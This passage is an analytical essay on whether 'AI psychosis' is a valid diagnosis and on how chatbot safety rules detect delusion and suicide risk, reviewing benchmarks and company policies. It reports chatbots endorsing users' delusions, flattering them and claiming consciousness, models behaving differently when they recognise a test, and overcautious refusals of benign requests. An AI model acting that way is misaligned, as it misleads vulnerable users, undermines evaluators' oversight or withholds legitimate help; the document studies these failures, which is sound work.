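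This objection seems right, since the media cases that Morrin's group collected appear to include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and short-lived psychoses. Unless someone can show that these patients have something in common besides the chatbot, it is a nearly decisive reason not to create a diagnosis. It is a weaker reason not to use the term as a loose description of a circumstance, the way doctors speak of postoperative complications without supposing that they are all one disease. But even as a description, the term can mislead by being too narrow. Au Yeung and colleagues worry that it draws attention away from harms that are not psychotic, such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

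Nielsen and Osler also doubt that any of this is new. Psychiatrists have recorded delusions about machines for over two centuries. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885 Victor Kandinsky wrote about a patient who believed that his tormentors used a special machine to put disturbing images into his head. In the early 2000s psychiatrists debated whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis, and Thomas Stompe and colleagues replied that such cases were "old wine in new bottles".

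These precedents fit the object cases well, but not the amplifier cases, which made up 18 of Vanderbilt's 28. Matthews's air loom never answered him or encouraged his beliefs. A closer precedent is *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to a close companion. Several researchers have used it as a model for what happens between users and chatbots. Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot is not insane and so cannot fill the role of the person with psychosis. The comparison is also a problem for supporters of a new diagnosis, because DSM-5 and ICD-11 have both dropped *folie à deux* as a separate disorder. If the manuals do not have a separate entry for delusions shared by two people, it is hard to see why they should add one for a person and a program.

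The dispute about cause is more difficult. Nielsen and Osler compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which nobody would accept as a diagnosis even though losing a job can contribute to a breakdown. Causation may also run the other way. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review of possible mechanisms, presents it as equally plausible that already vulnerable people are drawn to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens their condition.

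Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots could produce psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, clinics should be seeing far more of it. Torous's observation that no wave of patients has arrived seems to support their argument, although Vanderbilt's clinicians did report a rise. But the argument only rules out a large effect. If chatbots caused psychosis in one in 100,000 of their 800 million users each year, there would be 8,000 new cases a year, spread over most of the world's countries. A single clinic might see one case or none, and could easily conclude that nothing was happening.

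A condition with several causes can still be named after one of them. The manuals recognise substance-induced psychosis, even though, as Nielsen and Osler observe, some predisposition seems to play a part there too. A diagnosis under DSM-5 requires evidence that the symptoms began during or soon after use of the drug, and that the drug can produce them. Chatbot cases can often meet a version of the timing requirement, but nobody has yet shown that chatbots can produce the symptoms. Until someone does, it is accurate to call the psychosis "associated" with chatbots but not "induced" by them.

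### Where the category stands on the standard tests

Robins and Guze asked for five kinds of evidence. For "AI psychosis", only clinical description is at all developed, and the descriptions conflict. The category currently fails on exclusion criteria because none of the definitions above specifies when sleep loss, a stimulant or an existing bipolar disorder should rule out the label. This is why the UCSF patient is so hard to classify. The category has not been tested with laboratory studies, family studies or follow-up.

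Nobody has applied Kendell and Jablensky's test to AI psychosis either, by plotting a large group of patients to look for a zone of rarity between it and its neighbours. A clean boundary would be surprising, because the raters judged most of the Vanderbilt cases to be worsenings of existing symptoms. Both of Kendell and Jablensky's warning signs are present. Rival definitions pick out overlapping but different groups, and modest changes in the criteria move the Vanderbilt count from 3 to 56. Reliability is also unproven, because agreement among raters on one research team would not show that clinicians elsewhere would sort the same patients the same way.

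The category does somewhat better on utility because it has generated testable claims. Researchers can test whether first-episode patients are more susceptible by asking every patient the same questions about chatbots, and they can check whether cases become rarer as models become less sycophantic. But there is no good evidence yet that the label helps doctors predict the course of an illness or choose a treatment.

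Researchers would probably learn the most by following these patients over time. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported cases are what ICD-11 calls acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions come on suddenly, last for days or weeks and clear up well. If they are right, most of these patients should be well a year later. If many instead turn out to have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, chatbot use may have only coincided with the start of a familiar illness, or it may have made that illness start earlier. To tell which, researchers would also need to follow similar first-episode patients whose symptoms had not worsened with chatbot use. Vanderbilt's two comparison groups had a total of 11 first-episode patients, far too few for this purpose.

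## Choosing what a safety rule should detect

A company can write a rule without settling whether "AI psychosis" is a condition, because the rule could refer to a symptom, a pattern of use, the model's behaviour or an outcome in the user's life instead of a diagnosis. The choice determines how much the company has to guess about its users and which psychiatric disputes it has to take a position on.

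A man might spend two weeks developing a theory of prime numbers with a chatbot, then write that he has stopped sleeping and that the two of them have made a discovery that will change the world.

### Five targets for one conversation

| Target | What would trigger the rule | What the company can observe | What it must infer | Dispute it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The man is in a manic episode | His messages | Duration, impairment, medical history, use of drugs | Where one disorder ends and the next begins |
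| Symptom | He has a grandiose delusion | The belief as he states it | Whether he has good reason for it and could give it up | What separates a delusion from an overvalued idea |
| Pattern of use | He writes at all hours, every night | Times, message counts, length of the conversation | That this use is harming him | When heavy use becomes a disorder |
| Model behaviour | The chatbot calls the theory historic without checking it | Every word of the reply | That such replies do harm | Whether agreeing with a delusion makes it worse |
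| Outcome | He quits his job or enters hospital | Usually nothing | That it happened, and that the chatbot contributed | Whether chatbots cause psychosis or coincide with it |

A diagnosis requires the most guesswork. The man has mentioned only one or two possible signs of mania, and he has not said how long they have lasted. Even "stopped sleeping" is ambiguous, because people in a manic episode typically feel they need little sleep, whereas anxious people lie awake wanting it. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed only moderately on bipolar I disorder even after interviewing patients in person, and there is no reason to expect a program with a transcript to do better.

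A rule that targets a symptom such as delusion avoids the choice between bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, but someone still has to judge whether a belief is delusional. The content of the belief is less of a guide than it was a few years ago. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during prerelease testing, so someone who announces a discovery made with a chatbot may be right. Unlike a classifier that only reads the conversation, the chatbot can check the proof, point out an error and see how the person responds. If the person repairs the step or drops the claim, the belief isn't fixed. There is more reason to worry if they reply that the error is a sign meant for them.

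Patterns of use are easy to record but hard to interpret. Messages at two, four and six in the morning on five successive nights are fairly good evidence that someone is not sleeping at night, but a nurse on night shifts would leave the same record. A rule based on these patterns also raises the same dispute as gaming disorder. DSM-5 and ICD-11 both emphasize loss of control and damage to the rest of a person's life, which a count of hours does not measure.

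Outcomes matter most, but they come too late to help this man, and the company will rarely hear of them. The Vanderbilt team needed hospital notes to find its 28 patients. Outcomes are therefore a poor trigger for a safety rule. A company still needs outcome data to learn whether a rule based on something else works, because a chatbot could stop endorsing delusions altogether without changing the number of people in hospital.

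The model's behaviour is the only target the company can both see in full and change directly. If a user's proof is wrong and the chatbot calls it historic, the reply is bad whether the user is manic, mistaken or joking. The US attorneys general also targeted model behaviour when they demanded safeguards against "delusional outputs". Nobody has yet shown that such replies cause psychosis, but they are bad even if they don't, because they tell people that flawed proofs are correct.

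### Testing replies without diagnosing anyone

In a test of model behaviour, researchers fix the user's messages in advance, send the same ones to every model and grade only the replies. They assume the user's condition, as examiners do when an actor plays a patient in a medical exam. They don't have to diagnose anyone during the test, but the test relies on an earlier judgment that a deluded person would send these messages.

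Psychosis-bench, a 2025 test by Au Yeung and colleagues, uses 16 conversations written by a clinician. Each has 12 user messages, which move from loneliness or curiosity to an early delusion, then a fixed one, then a plan to act on it. The conversations come in pairs, with an explicit version in which the user openly states the delusion and the harmful plan, and an implicit version in which the user makes requests that look innocent. Another model gives each chatbot reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for confirming the delusion and one for helping with the plan, and records whether the chatbot suggested professional or social support.

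The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.91 for confirming delusions and 0.69 for enabling harm, and they suggested support in 37% of the turns that called for it. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed delusions least (0.26) and Gemini 2.5 Flash most (1.34), with GPT-5 at 0.42. The models did clearly worse in the implicit conversations. They tended to suggest support more often when the danger was suicide or medical neglect than when it was financial ruin, property damage or isolation. They may have been reacting to familiar warning words more than to the delusion.

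Au Yeung and colleagues interpret the average score of 0.91 as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. But a reply that neither confirms nor denies the delusion scores 1, so a model that was always neutral would average slightly worse than the models they tested. The large spread of scores (a standard deviation of 0.88) suggests that the average mixes good replies with terrible ones, which is still a problem. Counting a neutral reply as half a failure is a clinical judgment built into the scale.

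Shen and colleagues (2026) used single messages instead of conversations in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 statements that someone might type if they had the symptoms listed in the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes, which clinicians use to look for early signs of psychosis. They sorted the statements into unusual or delusional ideas, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication, and paired each with a control statement of similar length, structure and content but without the psychotic element. In late August 2025 the team gave all 158 statements to three versions of ChatGPT, and blinded clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

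Psychotic statements raised the odds of a worse rating 9-fold with GPT-5 Auto, 14-fold with GPT-4o and 43-fold with the free version. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the GPT-5 Auto result as nine times the rate, but odds are not rates. If 5% of control statements got a less than fully appropriate reply, odds nine times as high would mean that about 32% of psychotic statements did, roughly six times the rate. Odds 43 times as high would mean about 70%. The confidence intervals of the three versions overlap, but a direct comparison found GPT-5 Auto better than the free product. According to JAMA Network, this difference matters because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor.

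In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganised statements drew worse replies than delusional ones. The statements of the man with the prime numbers would have fallen into one of these two groups, and a developer who tested only for "delusions" might not have noticed the worse replies.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with real users instead of invented ones. The researchers collected transcripts from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, for example by encouraging delusions, and built the test from 18 of these people's conversations. They selected stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, claiming to be conscious or discouraging self-harm. At each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation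 up to that point and writes the next reply. The researchers use GPT-5.1 to score that reply and then return to the real transcript, so one bad answer doesn't affect the next.

These are the percentages of replies that showed four of the behaviours:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Attributes grand significance | Metaphysical themes | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.8 | 92.6 | 28.0 |
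| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.1 | 80.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 41.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 51.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 68.5 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

The original transcripts score high on delusions because the researchers selected stretches that showed the behaviour. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it scored far lower on a second run. Scoring lower than the original transcripts therefore proves little about a model, and the differences between models are the useful result. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about fifty times as often as GPT-5.4 on the same messages. Small gaps deserve less attention, because the judge's agreement with human raters was moderate (a kappa of 0.51).

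A model can score low on harmful responses and still fail to give protective ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed a delusion but also almost never discouraged self-harm. Moore and colleagues warn that a strong result does not show that a model is clinically safe.

GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the part being tested. A man two weeks into a conversation is closer to this condition than to the single messages that Shen and colleagues used. The deployed product may also behave differently from the bare model because it adds its own instructions and sometimes a memory of past conversations.

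### Anthropic's audits and the current models

Anthropic described a fourth method in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025). One Claude model, the auditor, acts out a troubling scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another Claude model grades the transcript, with human spot-checks. Unlike a fixed script, the auditor can respond to what the tested model writes and follow the conversation as it changes. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion. These reductions are relative, so an 80% drop could take a model from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%.

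The same models did badly when Anthropic had them continue old conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Some conversations may have needed little correction, because Anthropic had not selected only those that had gone wrong, but the company still saw significant room for improvement. It attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. The DelusionEval results fit this account, at least for relationships. Haiku 4.5 showed affection for the user or claimed a special bond in 13.6% of replies, compared with 27.0% for the larger and newer Opus 4.7.

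Anthropic has since replaced these models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, reports that it is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the best results yet on its automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. Its summary gives no separate result for encouraging delusions, and its chapter on mental health tests covers self-harm and disordered eating. These overall results don't show how often a current Claude model endorses a delusion. DelusionEval is more specific, but the newest models it tested date from the first half of 2026.

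A growing problem with all such tests is that models can often tell when they are being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found evidence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If models are more careful under test, they encourage delusions more often in real use than the audits suggest.

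### The novelist and the prophet

A novelist is writing about a man who believes that an AI has chosen him as its prophet. She asks a chatbot to write the AI's side of their conversations, and it produces a page of extravagant praise. The same page might do real damage to the man with the prime numbers. If so, a rule about replies isn't enough, because the company also has to know which kind of user is reading, and that requires the judgment about the user's mind that the rule was supposed to avoid.

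The tests give this objection some support. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% across the four behaviours that the researchers group as "delusional", but about two thirds of that score came from metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies. Talk of consciousness and destiny is alarming in some conversations but ordinary in a philosophy seminar or a fantasy novel. Psychiatric News Alert lists recognition as one component of a good response to psychosis, and a model can't recognise psychosis without assessing the user. *Technological folie à deux* (2026) argues that the risk comes from the interaction between a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases. On that view, few replies may be harmful in themselves.

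One answer is that the novelist wants a speech for a character, while the man wants to know whether his theorem is true. A chatbot can write the speech without ever sincerely telling a user that a broken proof is correct or that the user is a prophet. This distinction depends on the request, not on anyone's mental health, and it covers a good part of what DelusionEval measures, including overstating the chatbot's abilities and dismissing counterevidence.

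It works less well in a long role-play that one party has stopped treating as a game. Moore and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model, in its written reasoning, often justified its replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. When one user discussed AI sentience, the model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative. The conversations came from people who had reported being harmed, so it is not safe to assume that they were only stories.

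The chatbot can, however, ask the user, "Is this for the novel, or do you think it's happening to you?" A novelist can answer in a few seconds. Chatbots' current handling of suicide risk suggests that they ask too rarely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, published in 2026, clinicians rated chatbots on whether they detected a possible risk and whether they then confirmed it. On detection, clinicians found a high potential for harm in only 4 of 270 ratings because the chatbot had failed to flag the risk. On confirmation, they found a high potential for harm in 144 of 270 (53%) because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

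A company can also choose a response mild enough for both a person who may be suicidal and a novelist writing about suicide. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm deliberately flags fictional scenarios as well as apparent suicidal thoughts, and it shows a banner with sources of help. A novelist can ignore the banner, but she would be right to object if the chatbot refused to write her chapter.

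The objection is therefore partly right. A chatbot does need some information about the user, but only whether they mean what they write and intend to act on it, which is much less than a diagnosis. The objection is a bigger problem for the tests, because a model that contradicted every user, refused every request and always recommended a doctor would get a perfect score on psychosis-bench. Shen and colleagues use controls to guard against this, but their controls are ordinary statements rather than psychotic ones in a harmless setting. A better test would put the same psychotic statements in a short story and penalise models that treated the author as ill. Anthropic already does something similar for suicide by also measuring how often its models refuse benign requests. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of them.

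### Conviction, sleep and withdrawal instead of diagnoses

If a chatbot needs to know only a few things about a person, measuring them directly may be better than relying on a diagnosis. Following RDoC, a research framework built on graded functions instead of diagnoses, a developer could track conviction (how firmly the user holds a belief against evidence), sleep loss and withdrawal from other people, each on a scale. *Technological folie à deux* similarly names altered belief-updating, impaired reality-testing and social isolation as features that may put some users at higher risk.

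A chatbot can measure some of these dimensions better than others. Users often mention sleep, and the times of their messages provide a rough check. The chatbot can estimate conviction by offering counterevidence, as in the case of the proof. Withdrawal is harder to measure because someone who has stopped answering friends' calls may never mention it, or may have an ordinary reason, such as a work deadline. A chatbot can't use RDoC's biological measures because it has only the text and timing of people's messages.

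No single dimension is enough. A new parent who asks about feeding at four in the morning has lost a lot of sleep but needs no protection from delusions. A mathematician with a correct proof will defend it with total conviction. A combination of dimensions is more informative, especially when it is new for that person. But detecting a change requires a record of how the person usually behaves, and many users will not want a company to track their sleep and friendships. The company must also choose the threshold at which the chatbot responds. None of the four tests above scores users on these dimensions, so they provide no evidence that a program can do it reliably.

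Even so, dimensions look like the better basis for deciding what a chatbot writes next, because each suggests a specific action. The chatbot can stop proposing another night's work if the user hasn't slept, or suggest calling someone if the user has cut everyone off. "Possible bipolar I disorder" is a reason to recommend a psychiatrist, which is good advice but does little to help the chatbot decide what else to write. Diagnoses still matter when users volunteer them, since the chatbot doesn't have to infer them. "I have bipolar disorder and I haven't slept for three nights" is far more worrying than the sleeplessness alone.

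For the man with the prime numbers, a sensible chatbot would check the proof and tell him plainly where it fails, or that it seems to hold. It would also ask when he last slept and suggest that he show the work to a mathematician after a night's rest. If he is manic, this may not be enough, and the chatbot should encourage him to see a doctor soon. If he is merely excited, the advice delays him by only an evening.

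## Defining a crisis

Safety rules often reserve their strongest measures for users "in crisis", which is not a diagnosis in the DSM or the ICD. Depending on who wrote the rule, the phrase may cover any of these states:

| State | What it means | Something a user might write |
|---|---|---|
| General distress | Strong unhappiness or anxiety, with no thought of death or self-harm | "I failed the exam and I can't stop crying" |
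| Self-harm without suicidal intent | Injuring oneself, often to relieve emotional pain | "I hurt myself again, it's the only thing that calms me down" |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | Wishing to be dead, with no thought of bringing it about | "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" |
| Active suicidal thoughts | Thinking about killing oneself | "I keep thinking about killing myself" |
| Planning | Working out how, when or where | "I've decided how I would do it" |
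| Intent | Meaning to act on the thoughts | "I'm going to do it after my birthday" |
| Imminent danger | Likely to act within hours | "I'm doing it tonight" |
| Acute psychosis or mania | A severe loss of contact with reality, or a manic episode | "I haven't slept since Sunday and the signs are all for me" |

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes suicidal risk as a spectrum. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation.

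Self-harm and psychosis don't fit neatly on that spectrum. People who injure themselves without wanting to die are not suicidal at that moment, yet past self-harm is one of the most reliable signs of later suicide risk. A manic person may be euphoric, never think of death and still be in serious danger. The man with the prime numbers could be in crisis under a definition that includes mania, but not under one that covers only suicide.

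The threshold for a crisis greatly affects how many people a policy covers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that in 2022, 13.2 million American adults seriously thought about suicide, 3.8 million made a plan and 1.6 million made an attempt. A rule triggered by serious thoughts would cover over nine million more people than one triggered by a plan, including some who attempt suicide without planning it. Neither rule would cover someone who only wishes not to wake up.

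The same problem affects OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate implies 1.2 million users, but that figure does not include all of ChatGPT's suicidal users because it leaves out people who only hint or who state a passive wish to die. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a second estimate, 0.05% of messages, which also counts implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Converting that into a number of people would require knowing how many such messages each person sends.

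### Stated thoughts and future acts

Clinicians have tried for decades to predict which patients will kill themselves, with poor results. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years that used risk factors such as depression, hopelessness and earlier attempts to predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The predictions were only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that period.

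Gregory Carter and colleagues, also in 2017, pooled studies of the scales clinicians use to pick out high-risk patients. The positive predictive value for suicide was 5.5%, so about 18 out of every 19 people the scales flagged did not die by suicide during the studies. For self-harm it was 26.3%. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, similarly estimated from experience that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will kill themselves over the next couple of years, an estimate Saltz and Leibowicz quote.

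The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told clinicians in its 2022 self-harm guideline not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should receive treatment. NICE told them to ask instead what the patient needs and how to keep the patient safe.

Machine learning has not improved prediction much. In 2025 Matthew Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predicted suicide or self-harm, mostly from health records. About 6% of the people the algorithms classed as high risk later died by suicide, which is close to Carter's figure for the older scales.

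Chat logs may turn out to be better evidence, since people tell chatbots things that never reach a medical record. These studies also mostly followed patients over months or years, whereas an AI company wants to know what a user might do tonight. But to show that chat logs are better evidence, the company would have to compare its predictions with what users later did, which it rarely learns.

Detecting a stated thought is much easier than predicting an act. The thought is already in the text, so two clinicians can read the message and check whether the program was right, and the chatbot can ask the user about anything unclear. An act depends on later events that the transcript can't contain, such as whether a friend phones that evening. If two people write the same message, a program that reads nothing else has to give them the same score, even if only one goes on to make an attempt.

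Suicidal intent is still hard to identify from what people write. "This homework makes me want to die" is usually an exaggerated complaint. Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was suicidal but told a chatbot that he wasn't and that he was a student doing research. The chatbot accepted the story, and a classifier that relied on his literal statements would also have missed the risk.

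The risk in answering a question is also different from the danger the person asking it is in. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reused 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. The clinicians put a user who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice at the middle level. They put questions about the lethality of different methods at the top two levels, although a nurse or a crime writer might ask them. The ratings seem to measure how much harm a direct answer could do. They are useful for deciding what a chatbot should refuse, but a company that used them to decide whose family to contact would sometimes put a nurse or a crime writer ahead of a user who had reported suicidal thoughts.

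### What companies detect

Anthropic's published protocol covers a broad range of conversations, including the suicidal thoughts and fiction that its classifier flags and requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. A flag therefore means that suicide or self-harm is a subject of the conversation, and the user may be worried about another person. This breadth is sensible when a flag only triggers a banner, since a worried relative may want the helpline too, but the number of banners is not a count of suicidal users. For concerns that reach the company from outside, such as reports from other people, the protocol refers to the "specificity and imminency" of the risk, which is a much narrower question.

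One OpenAI taxonomy distinguishes explicit from implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. A second covers psychosis and mania, along with what OpenAI calls less severe signals, such as isolated delusions, and a third covers emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI treats psychosis and mania as mental health emergencies but doesn't describe emotional reliance that way, so its idea of an emergency includes more than suicide but not all forms of distress.

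Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, uses two detectors in sequence. The first flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm and produces many false alarms. The second, a slower language model, checks the flagged messages and removes most of those false alarms. If the second detector confirms the risk, a banner appears regardless of what the chatbot has written.

Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, checked this system against 20,000 real conversations. A language model searched them for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinical psychologists reviewed the conversations that it had flagged and Ash's classifier had missed. They found three cases of self-harm without suicidal intent in which the user had received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The result is impressive, but these counts are a lower bound on the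 failures, because nobody reviewed conversations that both programs had missed. The study also doesn't show how well Ash's detectors would work on the far more varied conversations people have with a general chatbot.

A low answer rate on high-risk questions about suicide is not enough to show good judgment, because a model may be avoiding nearly all questions on the subject. Of the 30 graded questions, Ash's underlying model directly answered none at the second-highest level of risk, while three versions of GPT-5 answered between 34% and 79% of them. But Ash's model also answered only about 5% of the questions at the lowest level, and the GPT-5 models answered all of those.

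Anthropic tries to measure both kinds of mistake. In December 2025, Anthropic published these results for suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Refusals of benign single messages | Appropriate handling of longer conversations | Appropriate replies when continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% | 56% | 36% |
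| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% | 86% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% | 78% | 73% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% | not given | not given |

Every model did well on clear single messages, including Opus 4.1, which mishandled nearly half of the longer conversations. A test that used only clear messages would have made Opus 4.1 look almost as good as its successors. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous single messages, such as fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress. The definition of a crisis makes the most difference for these messages, but unfortunately Anthropic published no separate score for them.

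Later results are harder to interpret. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model handled 94% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. The notes link the improvement to updated graders, which check whether the model referred the user to crisis services and was clear about the role of an AI. A change in what counts as appropriate could account for much of the apparent fall from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 64% for Opus 4.6 and the apparent recovery to 94% for Mythos Preview.

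Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm when it released the models in mid-2026. It said it had largely fixed these by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions the models receive on claude.ai. That fix would not automatically reach people who use the models through another company's app. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting such regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and finds comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

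In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published the broadest independent test so far, which evaluated 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. The newest variants tested dated from July, so the evaluation does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

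### How certain the detector must be

Suppose a response does an amount of good B when the user needs it and an amount of harm C when the user doesn't. The response is worth giving if the chance that the user needs it is above C / (B + C). If a needed banner does 50 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm, the company should show it whenever that chance is above about 2%. If a mistaken police visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, a visit is worth requesting only when the chance is above 50%. These ratios are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on, but any company that sets a threshold implicitly chooses a ratio.

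The responses also differ in what the detector has to be right about:

| Response | Published trigger | What has to be true | Harm if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive wording | Signs of distress (OpenAI) | The user is upset | The user feels patronised |
| Helpline banner | Possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fiction about them (Anthropic) | The subject has come up | Mild annoyance |
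| Change of model | "Sensitive conversations" (OpenAI) | The conversation needs more careful replies | An unwanted change of tone |
| Notice to a trusted contact | "Serious safety concern" about self-harm (OpenAI) | The user means it, and the danger is serious | Lost privacy, a strained relationship |
| Notice to a teenager's parents | "Possible signs of acute distress" (OpenAI) | The teenager is in serious trouble | Lost privacy, conflict at home |
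| Referral to police | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (OpenAI) | The user is likely to hurt someone soon | A frightening or violent encounter |

The first three responses depend on what is happening in the conversation, which a program can detect fairly well. A referral to police is the most harmful response and requires the most certainty, but it depends on what the user will do next. The suicide research gives little reason to think that anyone can predict that well from a transcript.

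A system can use supportive wording when it is hardly certain at all that a user is in crisis, because a kind reply does almost no harm if the user turns out to be fine. It needs to be only a little more certain to show a banner, provided the conversation continues alongside it. According to the policies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in February 2026, Google's Gemini redirects a user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation if it rates a prompt as highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself do harm. A detector accurate enough for Anthropic's banner may therefore not be accurate enough for Gemini's redirection.

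OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models that it considers safer. This has a moderate downside. A user who was only writing a sad story may find the new replies stiff, but nobody else learns anything about them. A company can reasonably change models when it only suspects a crisis.

Notifying another person is a much bigger step because the company can't take it back. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who must accept the role. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, with a target of under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but the notice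 doesn't include any of the chat.

These safeguards reduce the harm a mistake can do. The user chose the contact in advance, a person checks the program's judgment, and the notice reveals little. It seems reasonable to expect a friend to forgive several needless phone calls for one that mattered, so the review team probably doesn't need to be sure that the user will attempt suicide. The team should be fairly sure that the user was sincere and writing about themselves, which it can often judge from the conversation.

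OpenAI doesn't define "serious safety concern", and its descriptions of the trigger differ. The announcement refers to users who may have discussed "harming themselves", while OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* refers to "talking about suicide". A woman who cuts herself to relieve stress and has no wish to die fits the first description but not the second. She might well have agreed to a notice about suicide but be horrified by one about cutting. Neither description covers a man in a manic episode who never mentions self-harm, although he may need a friend's help just as urgently.

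The published wording for teenagers has also varied. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told parents that they might receive a notice about "possible signs of serious self harm". By April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) used the term "acute distress", which could include a panic attack or a psychotic episode.

Better wording would not help users the system fails to reach. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set up Trusted Contact. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on failed parental alerts. Human review can also be a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read.

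### When to call the police

OpenAI's published threshold for involving police is danger to other people. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred such cases. OpenAI's April 2026 policy again offers crisis resources for self-harm and reserves police referrals for harm to others.

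This choice is defensible because police can frighten a suicidal person or make the situation violent, and the fear of an enforced rescue already stops some people from asking for help. If users learned that a chatbot might send officers to their door, many would presumably stop telling it the truth, and the company could no longer detect their suicidal thoughts. But a blanket rule seems too strong for someone who writes that they have just taken an overdose. That person is reporting something that has already happened, so the evidence against prediction hardly applies. Crisis lines sometimes call emergency services in such cases, and an ambulance would be more useful than the police.

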